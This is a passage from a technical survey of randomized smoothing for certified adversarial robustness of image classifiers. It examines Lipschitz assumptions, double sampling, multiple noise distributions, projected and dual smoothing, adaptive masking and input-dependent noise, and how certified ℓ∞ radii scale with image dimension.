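The opponent's classifiers all switch abruptly from one label to another. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* excludes such jumps by assuming a Lipschitz bound, a limit $L$ on how much the base classifier's score can change per unit of ℓ2 distance. The smoothed classifier then averages scores between 0 and 1 instead of counting votes, and $p_A$ is the average score for $A$.

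The worst base classifier is now a ramp. Its score for $A$ falls from 1 to 0 at the steepest allowed rate, over a distance of $1/L$. Without the assumption, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ can change at a rate of at most $1/\sigma$. With it, the limit at an input with average score $p_A$ is

$$\frac{L\left[\Phi_\sigma\!\left(s_0+\tfrac1L\right)-\Phi_\sigma(s_0)\right]}{\varphi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\right)},$$

where $\Phi_\sigma(s)=\Phi(s/\sigma)$ and $s_0$ is the position of the ramp that gives the average score $p_A$. The paper divides $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by the largest value of this expression near the input to get the radius.

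Following the ramp all the way to the decision boundary gives a simpler description of the best possible radius. A ramp behaves like an abrupt step whose position is random, spread evenly over a distance of $1/L$. The radius is therefore the number $R$ for which

$$\Pr\!\left[\sigma Z+U\le R\right]=p_A,$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian value and $U$ is uniform between $-1/(2L)$ and $1/(2L)$. The assumption has the same effect on the radius as a little extra noise, but without the loss of accuracy that real noise would cause.

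With the paper's example values, $L=4$ and $\sigma=0.12$, the radius grows from 0.101 to 0.119 at $p_A=0.8$ and from 0.28 to 0.32 at $p_A=0.99$. With $\sigma=0.5$ the gain is about 1%, because the Gaussian noise is much wider than the ramp. Large ℓ∞ budgets, where the certificates are weakest, require large $\sigma$, so the assumption helps least for them.

The user also has to know $L$. A standard way to bound it is to multiply the limits on how much each layer can amplify a change, but the product can be far too large because the layers rarely all amplify the same change. The paper compares this product with an estimate obtained by searching near each input for places where the classifier is steep.

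| Network | Training noise | Estimate near the input | Product over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 23 billion |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 billion |

LiResNet is designed to have a small Lipschitz bound, and its product bound of 6 is close enough to the estimate to be useful. With $\sigma=0.12$, this bound increases the radius by about 8% at $p_A=0.8$. For the ordinary ResNet-110, the product bound allows such a steep ramp that the gain is practically zero. The smaller estimates cannot replace the product bound in a certificate because the search may have missed a steeper point.

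In an experiment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the Lipschitz-adjusted curve for LiResNet came closer to the network's accuracy under attack than the ordinary certificate did. But the adjusted figures use the estimate of $L$ and consider the rate of change only at the input. The paper presents them as an approximation that helps explain the gap, not as a guarantee. According to the paper, the accuracy under attack is probably somewhat too high, because the evaluation did not attack the smoothed classifier directly.

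None of this changes the rate in $d$. The ramp can point toward a corner of the cube, so an ℓ∞ certificate still has to divide the radius by $\sqrt d$. If instead the scores were known to change by at most $K$ per unit of *ℓ∞* distance, the average score for $A$ would stay above one half for every ℓ∞ change smaller than $(p_A-\tfrac12)/K$, whatever the dimension. But queries alone cannot prove that $K$ is small, and the ℓ2 limit gives only $K\le L\sqrt d$, which brings back the factor of $\sqrt d$.

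## Does sampling under a second noise distribution remove the bound?

Gradients and opposite pairs take more information from the same noisy copies, but a user can also draw new copies from a second noise distribution and count their labels. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li et al.) proves that this can give an ℓ2 radius that grows as $\sqrt d$ if the base classifier makes almost no mistakes close to the input. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ would then give an ℓ∞ radius independent of dimension. The gains in experiments are far smaller because a limited number of queries cannot confirm that errors are rare enough.

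### A worst case with two constraints

The smoothed classifier does not change, and its noise still comes from one distribution. The second distribution serves only to learn more about the base classifier. Let $X$ be the original input plus smoothing noise, $Y$ the attacked input plus smoothing noise, and $W$ the original input plus noise from the second distribution. The user estimates $Q_A=\Pr[f(W)=A]$ by counting labels, and the opponent now has to match two probabilities:

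$$\min_f\ \Pr[f(Y)=A]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr[f(X)=A]=p_A,\quad \Pr[f(W)=A]=Q_A.$$

In the main version of the method, the second noise is the smoothing noise with every vector longer than some length $T$ removed. $Q_A$ is then the share of correct answers inside a ball of radius $T$ around the input, and $p_A$ and $Q_A$ together give the share outside it. Suppose half of the noisy copies fall inside the ball, $p_A=0.9$, and $Q_A=1$. All the errors then lie outside the ball, where the base classifier is wrong on one copy in five. Under Gaussian noise, a half-space classifier with the same $p_A$ would make about as many errors inside the ball as outside, so the base classifier cannot be one.

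The opponent's best choice is to return $A$ wherever

$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)}<\lambda_1+\lambda_2\,\frac{\mu_W(z)}{\mu_X(z)},$$

where $\mu_X$, $\mu_Y$ and $\mu_W$ are the densities and the numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ make the two probabilities come out right. For the truncated noise, $\mu_W/\mu_X$ is a constant $\nu$ inside the ball and zero outside. The opponent therefore solves two ordinary Neyman-Pearson problems, with the threshold $\lambda_1+\nu\lambda_2$ inside the ball and $\lambda_1$ outside. Li and colleagues derive this rule from the dual problem, which maximises over $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ instead of over classifiers. They prove that both problems have the same value, so no proof can get a larger radius from the same two probabilities.

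The procedure runs as follows.

1. Query the base classifier on 50,000 copies under each noise, and compute lower and upper confidence bounds on $p_A$ and $Q_A$.
2. Choose a candidate radius, and find the pair of probabilities within the bounds that helps the opponent most.
3. Find the two thresholds that produce these probabilities, by binary search.
4. Calculate the probability of $A$ after an attack of the candidate length, and check that it exceeds one half.
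5. Raise or lower the candidate radius and repeat from step 2.

Ordinary smoothing needs only a lower bound on $p_A$, but here an upper bound matters too. For a given $p_A$, the worst-case classifier for the ordinary certificate has a particular value of $Q_A$. Any other value, higher or lower, rules out that classifier and enlarges the certificate, so the user has to consider the whole interval.

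The integral in step 4 reduces from thousands of dimensions to one, the noise length, because both kinds of noise are spherically symmetric. At each length, the opponent's region cuts a sphere with flat boundaries, and the share of a sphere on one side of a flat cut has a known formula. All this takes 3 to 11 seconds per image, compared with about 200 seconds for the queries on ImageNet.

The symmetry also means the method certifies an ℓ2 ball, so the user still divides its radius by $\sqrt d$ to get an ℓ∞ radius. The ℓ2 radius must grow with $d$ to keep the ℓ∞ radius from shrinking.

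### How the radius could grow with the dimension

The concentration assumption is that the base classifier returns $A$ on all noisy copies whose Gaussian noise is shorter than $T$, except for a set of zero volume. Li and colleagues set $T$ so that a fixed share of Gaussian noise vectors, such as half, are shorter than $T$. Since nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have a length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, $T$ is also close to $\sigma\sqrt d$.

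Under this assumption $Q_A=1$, and the opponent can place errors only outside the ball. The theorem also needs smoothing noise whose length varies, so they use the generalized Gaussian density of Zhang's group, in the form

$$\pi(\varepsilon)\ \propto\ \|\varepsilon\|_2^{-2k}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\varepsilon\|_2^2}{2\sigma'^2}\right),\qquad \sigma'=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{d-2k}}.$$

The choice of $\sigma'$ keeps the average squared length of the noise vectors at $\sigma^2d$, the same as for a Gaussian. When $k$ is close to $d/2$, individual lengths vary widely. In the ImageNet experiments, $d/2-k$ is 4, and the middle half of the noise vectors have lengths between 0.80 and 1.13 times $\sigma\sqrt d$. For Gaussian noise, the middle half have lengths within about 0.1% of $\sigma\sqrt d$.

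The distribution of squared lengths is also skewed, with a few very long vectors that raise the average. The median is only $0.918\,\sigma^2d$. An attack $\delta$ is nearly perpendicular to almost all of the noise, so by Pythagoras' theorem it moves a noisy copy to a squared distance of about $\|\varepsilon\|_2^2+\|\delta\|_2^2$ from the original input. The copy stays inside the ball if this sum is below $\sigma^2d$. Half of the copies have room for at least $0.082\,\sigma^2d$, so $A$ keeps its majority as long as

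$$\|\delta\|_2<0.29\,\sigma\sqrt d.$$

The ℓ∞ radius is then $0.29\sigma$ in any high dimension. At $\sigma=0.5$ that is about 36/255, more than four times the largest perturbation budget in common use.

The published theorem has a smaller constant, guaranteeing an ℓ2 radius of at least $0.02\,\sigma\sqrt d$ whenever $d/2-k$ is at most 15 and $d$ is large enough. This corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 2.6/255 at $\sigma=0.5$. If $T$ covers half of the Gaussian noise, the proof as written holds only when $d$ is at least 40,000, so it applies to ImageNet but not to MNIST or CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues point out that the radius cannot grow faster than $\sqrt d$ for images, because two images with values from 0 to 1 are at most $\sqrt d$ apart.

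### Why the impossibility theorems still hold

The theorem by Yang and colleagues limits the guarantees that hold for every base classifier with a given $p_A$. Knowing $Q_A$ rules out many of those classifiers, including the half-space that made the ordinary certificate tight, so the theorem does not apply to the new certificate.

Li and colleagues prove that, in principle, a single second noise distribution $Q_A$ is enough to find the exact robust radius of a two-class smoothed classifier, if $Q_A$ covers exactly the region that the base classifier labels $A$. If every query under $Q_A$ returns $A$, and the region contains a share $p_A$ of the smoothing noise, then the base classifier can return $A$ nowhere else. However, constructing $Q_A$ requires already knowing this region.

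They also prove that the choice of smoothing noise matters. Suppose the base classifier is right exactly inside the ball and wrong everywhere else. If the user smooths it with a Gaussian, or with a generalized Gaussian whose $k$ does not grow with $d$, then for any constant $c>0$, no method can certify an ℓ2 radius of $c\sqrt d$ once $d is large enough. Nearly all the noise has a length close to the radius of the ball, so a shift proportional to $\sqrt d$ pushes nearly every noisy copy of the input out of the ball. This shift changes the smoothed classifier's label, so more information about the classifier would not help. A trained network may be right on many points outside the ball, in which case this result does not limit its robustness.

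### What happens if a few errors remain

A network is unlikely to be perfect inside the ball, so Li and colleagues also simulated cases with some errors there. They set $p_A=0.6$ and let the error rate inside the ball fall with the dimension as $\exp(-d^{\alpha})$. (The paper calls $\exp(-d^{\alpha})$ the probability of a correct answer, but the results make sense only if it is the probability of an error.) The certified radius was roughly the ordinary one multiplied by $d^{\alpha/1.18}$. The table applies this formula to an ImageNet-sized input.

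| $\alpha$ | Error rate inside the ball | Radius, as a multiple of the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 27 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 52,000 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 in $3\times10^{15}$ | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1 in $10^{168}$ | 156 |

The ordinary radius at $p_A=0.6$ is about a quarter of $\sigma$, so even 7.5 times that is less than $2\sigma$. The last two rows also assume error rates that nobody could verify. If all 50,000 queries under the second noise return $A$, the user can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1 in 6,600.

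In another simulation, this sampling error quickly suppressed the $\sqrt d$ growth. Double sampling still certified a larger radius than the ordinary method, and the difference grew with more queries.

With 100,000 queries under one Gaussian noise, no method can reliably certify an ℓ2 radius above about $4.35\sigma$, and adding a second spherically symmetric noise does not raise this limit. The opponent can place its errors in a cone instead of behind a flat boundary. The cone has its tip at the input, points towards a corner of the ℓ∞ cube and contains one random direction in 147,000. For an ImageNet-sized input, its sides are 89.4° from its axis. Under spherically symmetric noise, only the direction of the noise determines whether a noisy copy of the input falls inside the cone. All 100,000 queries therefore miss the cone about half the time, however the user divides them among such distributions.

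But moving the input about $4.35\sigma$ towards the corner puts half of the Gaussian copies inside the cone. For the generalized Gaussian used on ImageNet, about $4.1\sigma$ is enough. Under the exact concentration assumption, the radius would be $0.29\,\sigma\sqrt d$, which is $111\sigma$ on ImageNet. Reliably certifying that radius from queries alone would take more than $10^{2700}$ queries.

Sampling under a second noise distribution removes the bound only if the user knows the probabilities almost exactly. With a fixed number of queries and a fixed $\sigma$, the ℓ∞ radius still shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$.

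### Measured gains

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 images from each of three datasets. Ordinary smoothing used 100,000 queries per image, and double sampling split the same number equally between the two noise distributions. Both methods certified the same networks under the same generalized Gaussian noise. The table gives certified accuracy for networks trained on noisy images, and each figure is the best result from three noise levels.

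| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary certificate | Double sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 9.1/255 | 88.4% | 89.8% |
| MNIST | 2 | 18/255 | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 4.6/255 | 18.9% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 9.2/255 | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 0.66/255 | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| ImageNet | 2 | 1.3/255 | 13.7% | 18.7% |

Double sampling gave similar improvements with two other training methods. One of them trains the network to make consistent predictions under different noise. With that method, double sampling raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2 from 35.6% to 41.9% on MNIST, from 13.8% to 15.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.1% to 22.6% on ImageNet.

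These gains are real but far smaller than growth in proportion to $\sqrt d$ would give. By interpolation between the published radii, double sampling matches the accuracy that the ordinary certificate has at an ℓ2 radius of 2 at a radius about 8% larger on MNIST, 10% larger on CIFAR-10 and 15% larger on ImageNet. The advantage may grow slightly with dimension, but $\sqrt d$ is 14 times as large on ImageNet as on MNIST.

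Double sampling looked more promising in an earlier test, where it roughly doubled the certified radius on 100 ImageNet images, using a network from Salman and colleagues and up to 800,000 queries. That network had trained on ordinary Gaussian noise, but the test smoothed it with generalized Gaussian noise. When Li and colleagues trained networks on the generalized noise, certified accuracy rose overall, but the ordinary certificate improved more, and most of double sampling's advantage disappeared. They suggest that training designed for double sampling could restore the advantage, since existing methods all aim to improve the ordinary certificate.

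The comparison also omits the strongest competitor, ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training and the usual certificate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this performs about as well as generalized Gaussian noise with double sampling, or slightly better. The second noise compensates for a less effective smoothing noise but does not improve on the state of the art.

### How well trained networks meet the assumption

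The evidence in favour is a plot of accuracy against noise length for 100 ImageNet images, again with a network from Salman and colleagues. For a significant share of the images, the network was right nearly every time until the noise length reached about $\sigma\sqrt d$ at $\sigma=0.5$. But in a plot made from samples, an error rate of one in a million looks the same as zero, and that difference greatly affects the size of the certificate.

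The assumption fits less well on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where a generalized Gaussian with 80% of the original $\sigma$ worked better as the second noise than the truncated noise in the theorem. Li and colleagues used the truncated noise only on ImageNet, and explain that it works better when the network comes closer to meeting the assumption.

Taken literally, the assumption cannot hold for most of a dataset at these noise levels. If two images with different labels both meet it, their balls cannot overlap, because every region inside the overlap would need two labels. The images must therefore be at least $2\sigma\sqrt d$ apart. At $\sigma=0.5$ that is the full diagonal of the set of valid images, so every colour value would have to be 0 in one image and 1 in the other. At $\sigma=0.25$ the root-mean-square difference between their colour values would have to be at least 0.5, which is probably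 larger than for most pairs of photographs.

The overlap is a tiny share of either ball, so this argument does not rule out a weaker assumption that allows only extremely rare errors and could still support a large radius. But someone would have to establish that assumption without counting labels, for example by analysing the network's weights.

### An independent reproduction

Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023) repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments three times with the original code in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*. They lacked the computing power for ImageNet. They report CIFAR-10 accuracies within 1.7% of the original values, although one entry in their table is 4.2 percentage points lower. Double sampling again outperformed the ordinary certificate in most settings.

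In their additional experiments, this advantage depended on the smoothing noise. With ordinary Gaussian noise, double sampling did no better than the usual certificate, and often slightly worse. For a CIFAR-10 network at $\sigma=0.5$, the average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.503 with the usual certificate and 0.496 with double sampling. With generalized Gaussian noise, double sampling raised the average from 0.435 to 0.467, still below both averages for ordinary Gaussian noise.

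The second noise distribution adds little here because ordinary Gaussian copies all have nearly the same length. The truncated copies therefore look almost the same as the rest, and $Q_A$ adds little information to $p_A$. Each probability also gets only half of the queries, which widens its confidence interval.

Gupta and colleagues also varied the number of queries. The average radius rose up to about 10,000 queries and hardly changed after that. They had expected it to keep rising because of the method's theoretical advantages.

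### Noise with other exponents

Shu and colleagues asked whether a different exponent in the noise density would improve double sampling. They replaced $\|\varepsilon\|_2^2$ in the exponential with $\|\varepsilon\|_2^{\eta}$, keeping the factor $\|\varepsilon\|_2^{-2k}$ and the average squared length. They proved that exponents such as 1 and ½ also give a radius of at least $0.02\,\sigma\sqrt d$ under the concentration assumption. The exact constants they computed were larger for smaller exponents in nearly all cases.

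The reason is the same skew as before. A smaller exponent produces more very long noise vectors, which pushes the median length further below the average and leaves more room inside the ball. In the ImageNet setting, changing $\eta$ from 2 to 1 raises the constant from about 0.29 to 0.43.

Trained networks showed the opposite pattern. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet with double sampling, for base classifiers all trained on the generalized Gaussian with $\eta=2$.

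| Smoothing noise | ℓ2 radius 1 | ℓ2 radius 2 | ℓ2 radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized, η = 0.5 | 26.3% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Generalized, η = 1 | 32.8% | 13.1% | 0.5% |
| Generalized, η = 2 | 35.2% | 18.8% | 6.1% |
| Generalized, η = 8 | 36.8% | 20.7% | 10.1% |
| Ordinary Gaussian | 38.0% | 21.5% | 11.4% |

Raising the exponent from 2 to 8 gained up to 6.4 percentage points, at a radius of 3.25. But ordinary Gaussian noise did better, even though the networks had trained on the generalized kind. Shu and colleagues conclude that the Gaussian result is probably an upper limit for the whole family. They attribute the reversal to the concentration assumption, which real classifiers do not satisfy well.

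If the assumption held for these networks, the noise with the best constant should have certified the most images. The order in the table is the reverse of the predicted one, which is stronger evidence against the assumption than the small size of the gains. Double sampling also helped less as the exponent grew, so the noise that certifies the most images benefits least from the second distribution.

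### Using many noise distributions

Ettedgui and colleagues generalize the idea by keeping one noise distribution for smoothing and letting the user query the base classifier under any number of others. The extra queries happen only during certification, so they cannot lower the smoothed classifier's accuracy, and each new probability can only enlarge the certificate.

They first show how much a single noise distribution can miss. Suppose the noise is uniform in a ball of radius $r$ and the input sits at the tip of a very narrow cone, with label $B$ inside the cone and $A$ everywhere else. Almost every noisy copy has label $A$, even after an attack. But the ordinary certificate has to assume that every point the attack brings into the ball has label $B$. As $d$ grows with $r$ fixed, these new points fill almost the whole ball, and the certificate guarantees nothing. This is partly because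 the noise on each coordinate shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ when $r$ is fixed. If $r$ grows as $\sqrt d$ instead, the share of new points stays about constant, and the certificate is still too small but doesn't vanish as $d$ grows.

To look for such gaps in real networks, they compared the top-class probability on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise of two slightly different radii. If the ordinary certificate is exact, the probability must fall as the noise radius grows. The probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, which suggests that their certificates are too small. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if the two probabilities were almost equal, sampling error alone would produce an increase about half the time.

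Their main theorem is that, for smoothing with uniform noise in a cube, probabilities under a finite set of noise distributions can approximate the exact worst-case probability of $A$ arbitrarily closely. The proof divides the space around the input into a grid of small cubes and queries the base classifier with uniform noise on each cube. If the probability of $A$ on a cube is 1, the classifier returns $A$ on essentially all of it, so the user counts that cube as $A$. The user treats all other cubes as errors. This underestimates the region labelled $A$, but by less as the grid becomes finer.

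This grid also shows the direction in which errors lie, so unlike symmetric noise centred on the input, it can distinguish a classifier that depends on one pixel from one that depends on all of them.

The construction is purely theoretical because it requires too many queries. Cutting each axis into just two parts produces $2^d$ cubes, about $10^{236}$ for MNIST and $10^{925}$ for CIFAR-10, and each cube needs its own set of queries. Even with that many queries, a finite sample cannot prove that a probability is exactly 1. Ettedgui and colleagues acknowledge that the number of noise distributions grows exponentially with the dimension.

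Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of noise distributions needed. If the user knows that the boundary is a cone with its tip at the input, only the cone's angle is unknown, and the probabilities under two uniform noises of different sizes determine it exactly. The paper suggests that something similar might work for ReLU networks, whose decision boundaries consist of flat pieces, but does not prove it. A large network can have an enormous number of pieces, and the user would have to know their arrangement well enough for a few probabilities to determine the rest.

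The worst case is hard to compute even with a moderate number of noise distributions. The opponent's rule has one multiplier for each distribution, and finding them all means solving an optimisation problem in which every step requires a separate estimate of an integral. Some of the quantities are also too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, such as the volume of a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, which is about $e^{-1504}$.

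Ettedgui and colleagues offer partial remedies. With Gaussian noises, the integrals can be estimated by sampling in two dimensions. With $n$ uniform noises, the multipliers affect the result only through at most $2^n$ possible regions, which a program can search when $n$ is small. They did not implement a certificate and describe the remaining obstacles as computational.

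## Can smoothing in fewer dimensions, or with noise fitted to the input, help?

The factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from the number of values that receive noise, so one possible remedy is to add noise to fewer of them. Shrinking the image first does not alone increase the ℓ∞ radius, because a classifier that averages neighbouring pixels gets the same radius from ordinary smoothing of the full image.

### Keeping only the main directions

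*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) chooses the smaller space with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training images vary most. The method keeps an image's coordinates along the first $p$ directions, adds Gaussian noise to those $p$ numbers, rebuilds an image from them and classifies it. For CIFAR-10 it keeps 450 of the 3,072 directions.

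Let the columns of the matrix $U$ be the kept directions. If the classifier has a certified radius $R$ in the smaller space, its label cannot change for any $\delta$ with

$$\|U^{\mathsf T}\delta\|_2\le R.$$

This region is a cylinder. It has radius $R$ in the kept directions and no limit in the others, because the classifier ignores them.

Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an ordinary noise-trained network using only low-variance directions, which contribute almost nothing to what an image looks like. With about four times the ℓ∞ budget, these attacks succeeded about as often as unrestricted ones. The projected classifier ignores these directions, so it is immune to such attacks.

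However, the noise in the kept directions is as large as before, because projecting Gaussian noise on the whole image gives Gaussian noise with the same $\sigma$ in $p$ dimensions. Ordinary smoothing of the same classifier would therefore produce the same vote shares, and Pfrommer and colleagues find similar values of $R$ with both methods.

They measure success by the volume of the certified region within the set of valid images. On CIFAR-10, the median volume was at least $10^{-3175}$, compared with $10^{-4377}$ for ordinary smoothing, while accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.8%. The gain of 1,202 orders of magnitude is so large mainly because the images have 3,072 dimensions. In that many dimensions, an ℓ2 ball's volume grows by the same factor when its radius increases from 0.50 to 1.24. The cylinder's extra volume also comes from directions that an attacker can avoid.

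The certified ℓ∞ radius depends on the corner of the cube that moves the image furthest in the kept directions. The main direction of variation among photographs is close to overall brightness, so an attacker who brightens every pixel by $\epsilon$ moves the image almost the full $\epsilon\sqrt d$ within the kept space. The certified radius is therefore still about $R/\sqrt d$, even though a typical corner moves the image only $\epsilon\sqrt p$ in the kept directions, which is $21\epsilon$ for $p=450$, compared with $55\epsilon$ in the full space.

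A different choice of $p$ directions could gain at most a factor of $\sqrt{d/p}$ for the same $R$, because some corner of the ℓ∞ ball always shifts the input by at least $\epsilon\sqrt p$ within those directions. The gain reaches that limit if the classifier keeps $p$ individual pixel values and discards the rest.

### Dividing the image in two

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) keeps every pixel by splitting the input into two smaller images. In each 2×2 block, one image gets the pixels on one diagonal and the other gets the rest. Two networks classify these images under separate Gaussian noise, and the smoothed classifier adds up their class probabilities.

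Let $p_l$ and $p_r$ be the probabilities of $A$ on the two halves. If an attack changes one half by an ℓ2 distance $a$ and the other by $b$, the usual half-space argument applies to each. With two labels, $A$ keeps its majority as long as

$$a+b<\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_l)+\Phi^{-1}(p_r)\right).$$

The shortest successful attack changes both halves equally, which gives the certified radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_l)+\Phi^{-1}(p_r)\right).$$

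If both probabilities equal $p_A$, this is $\sqrt2$ times the ordinary radius. An ℓ∞ attacker moves each half by up to $\epsilon\sqrt{d/2}$, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is $R/\sqrt d$, again $\sqrt2$ times the ordinary one for every $d$. Dividing the image unevenly could raise the ℓ∞ gain towards 2, but only if a network could classify a tiny fragment of the image as reliably as the rest.

Xia and colleagues present the gain as a better rate. They write that the ℓ2 radius of ordinary smoothing falls as $1/\sqrt d$, while theirs falls as $1/\sqrt m+1/\sqrt n$, where $m$ and $n$ are the sizes of the two parts and $m+n=d$. When the parts are equal, that sum is $2\sqrt2/\sqrt d$, so the rate in $d$ is the same.

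The ordinary ℓ2 radius falls as the image dimension $d$ grows only if the noise level on each pixel, $\sigma$, shrinks. Xia and colleagues take their rate from the ℓ2 bound by Wu's group. With $\sigma$ fixed, neither that bound nor the Gaussian radius falls with $d$, but Xia and colleagues plot the bounds with $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$. For any $\sigma$, their bound is about $\sqrt2$ times the ordinary one.

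Even the factor of $\sqrt2$ may not be a real advantage. If neighbouring pixels were identical, an ordinary classifier could average them in pairs and tolerate $\sqrt2$ times as much noise with the same $p_A$. Their method at $\sigma$ should therefore be compared with ordinary smoothing at $\sqrt2\sigma$. They report such a comparison, using noise levels of 0.18 and 0.36 for their method and 0.25 and 0.5 for ordinary smoothing. Consistency training, in the table below, encourages a network to give the same answer under different noise.

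| Dataset and training | Method | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | Ordinary | 42.4% | 22.2% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | Two halves | 50.2% | 24.7% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | Ordinary | 57.2% | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | Two halves | 59.2% | 37.2% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet, noise | Ordinary | 48.4% | 38.0% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet, noise | Two halves | 52.0% | 38.4% | 25.4% |
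| ImageNet, consistency | Ordinary | 54.0% | 42.2% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, consistency | Two halves | 58.4% | 44.1% | 35.2% |

The gains are clearest at small radii and mostly vanish at large ones, which matter most for ℓ∞. The ImageNet figures come from 500 images, so differences of two points could be due to chance. The method also uses two networks and twice as many runs per image, and combining networks is known to help ordinary smoothing too.

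With $\sigma=0.5$, the noise-trained version certified 21.0% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 2, where the paper lists zero for ordinary smoothing. The zero arises because the number of samples limits the radius that ordinary smoothing can certify at $\sigma=0.5$. Cohen and colleagues had certified 19% at that radius using ordinary smoothing with $\sigma=1$.

Xia and colleagues report their largest gains with a diffusion denoiser, up to 10.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but their proof does not cover those results. It requires each network's output to depend on only one half of the image. In the diffusion version, they rejoin the two noisy halves before denoising, so an attack on one half can affect both outputs. They argue that attacks have little influence on the denoiser, which may be true but is not a guarantee. A valid certificate for this version would lose the factor of $\sqrt2$.

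### Masking the irrelevant pixels

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, designed a method specifically for ℓ∞. It looks at the image twice:

1. Add noise of size $\sigma_1$ to the whole image. From this noisy copy, a network predicts a mask $w$, which has a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
2. Multiply the original image by the mask and add noise of size $\sigma_2\|w\|_2/\sqrt d$.
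3. Combine the two noisy images in a weighted average and classify the result.

The second noise can be smaller because masking reduces how far an attacker can move the image. If every value changes by at most $\epsilon$, the masked image moves by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_2$ in ℓ2 distance, instead of $\epsilon\sqrt d$. An ℓ2 attacker could put the whole change on unmasked pixels, so the method has no such advantage under ℓ2.

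The mask depends on the input, so an attack can alter it. Lyu and colleagues handle this with f-differential privacy, a version of differential privacy that describes how well any test could tell two inputs apart. For Gaussian noise, it gives the same exact radius as the Neyman-Pearson argument. Its composition rule also shows that two noisy looks reveal no more than a single look with noise $\sigma$, where

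$$\frac1{\sigma^2}=\frac1{\sigma_1^2}+\frac1{\sigma_2^2},$$

even if the second look depends on the result of the first. With two labels, the certified ℓ∞ radius is still $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)/\sqrt d$. Any improvement has to come from a higher $p_A$.

To test this, they placed CIFAR-10 images at random positions along the edges of larger, irrelevant background photographs. The table shows ordinary accuracy at $\sigma=1$ on 200 test images.

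| Side of the full image, in pixels | Ordinary smoothing | Fixed mask | Adaptive mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no background) | 48.0% | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| 48 | 42.5% | 45.1% | 47.6% |
| 64 | 41.3% | 40.0% | 50.4% |
| 96 | 33.8% | 36.9% | 56.3% |

Accuracy with the adaptive mask rises as the background grows, because a good mask then removes more of the image, which reduces the second noise. When the image is 96 pixels a side, the relevant part is one ninth of it. With $\sigma_1=\sigma_2=\sqrt2\sigma$, as in these experiments, a perfect mask reduces the second noise to $0.47\sigma$.

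But $\sqrt d$ is also three times larger at 96 pixels than at 32, so the same vote share certifies an ℓ∞ radius only a third as large. Keeping the radius constant requires tripling $\sigma$. This triples the first noise but leaves the second unchanged, because the second depends on the size of the relevant part. As the background grows, the noise in the first look eventually hides the object that the mask has to find. The method can therefore give a large constant gain when most of an image is irrelevant, but it does not improve the rate in $d$. It could not in general, since the theorem of Yang and colleagues also covers schemes that vary with the input.

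The gains were large on 160×160-pixel photographs of faces, where the task was to decide whether the mouth was slightly open. The mouth could be almost anywhere in the image. At $\sigma=0.5$, the mask raised certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 from 45.0% to 79.3%. At $\sigma=1$ and a radius of 2/255, it raised accuracy from 21.3% to 49.3%. Certifying a radius of 8/255 on images of this size would still require a $\sigma$ of at least 2.3 with 100,000 queries.

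The gains were much smaller on unmodified ImageNet photographs, presumably because distinguishing a thousand classes leaves less of the image to discard. Certified accuracy at 1.3/255 rose from 21.7% to 23.1%. The extra step roughly doubles the time per image, from 12 to 26 seconds in the CIFAR-10 test without backgrounds.

### A noise level for each image

Some images are easy to classify even under heavy noise, while others need light noise, so no single noise level $\sigma$ suits both. Several groups chose the best $\sigma$ for each test image and then applied the usual formula. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* shows that those certificates are invalid, because the formula assumes that the attacked image receives noise with the same $\sigma$ as the original.

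If the levels differ, the most fragile classifier no longer has a flat boundary. Its errors fill a ball or everything outside a ball, because the length of the noise reveals which level the user applied. Suppose the original image receives noise $\sigma_0$ and the attacked one receives a smaller $\sigma_1$. The paper proves that no certificate is possible, however close together the two images are, if

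$$\log\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2}+1-\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2}<\frac{2\log(1-p_A)}{d}.$$

At $p_A=0.999$, $\sigma_1$ must be at least 95.3% of $\sigma_0$ on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on ImageNet. The allowed relative difference between them shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. To certify a useful distance, $\sigma_1$ must be even closer to $\sigma_0$.

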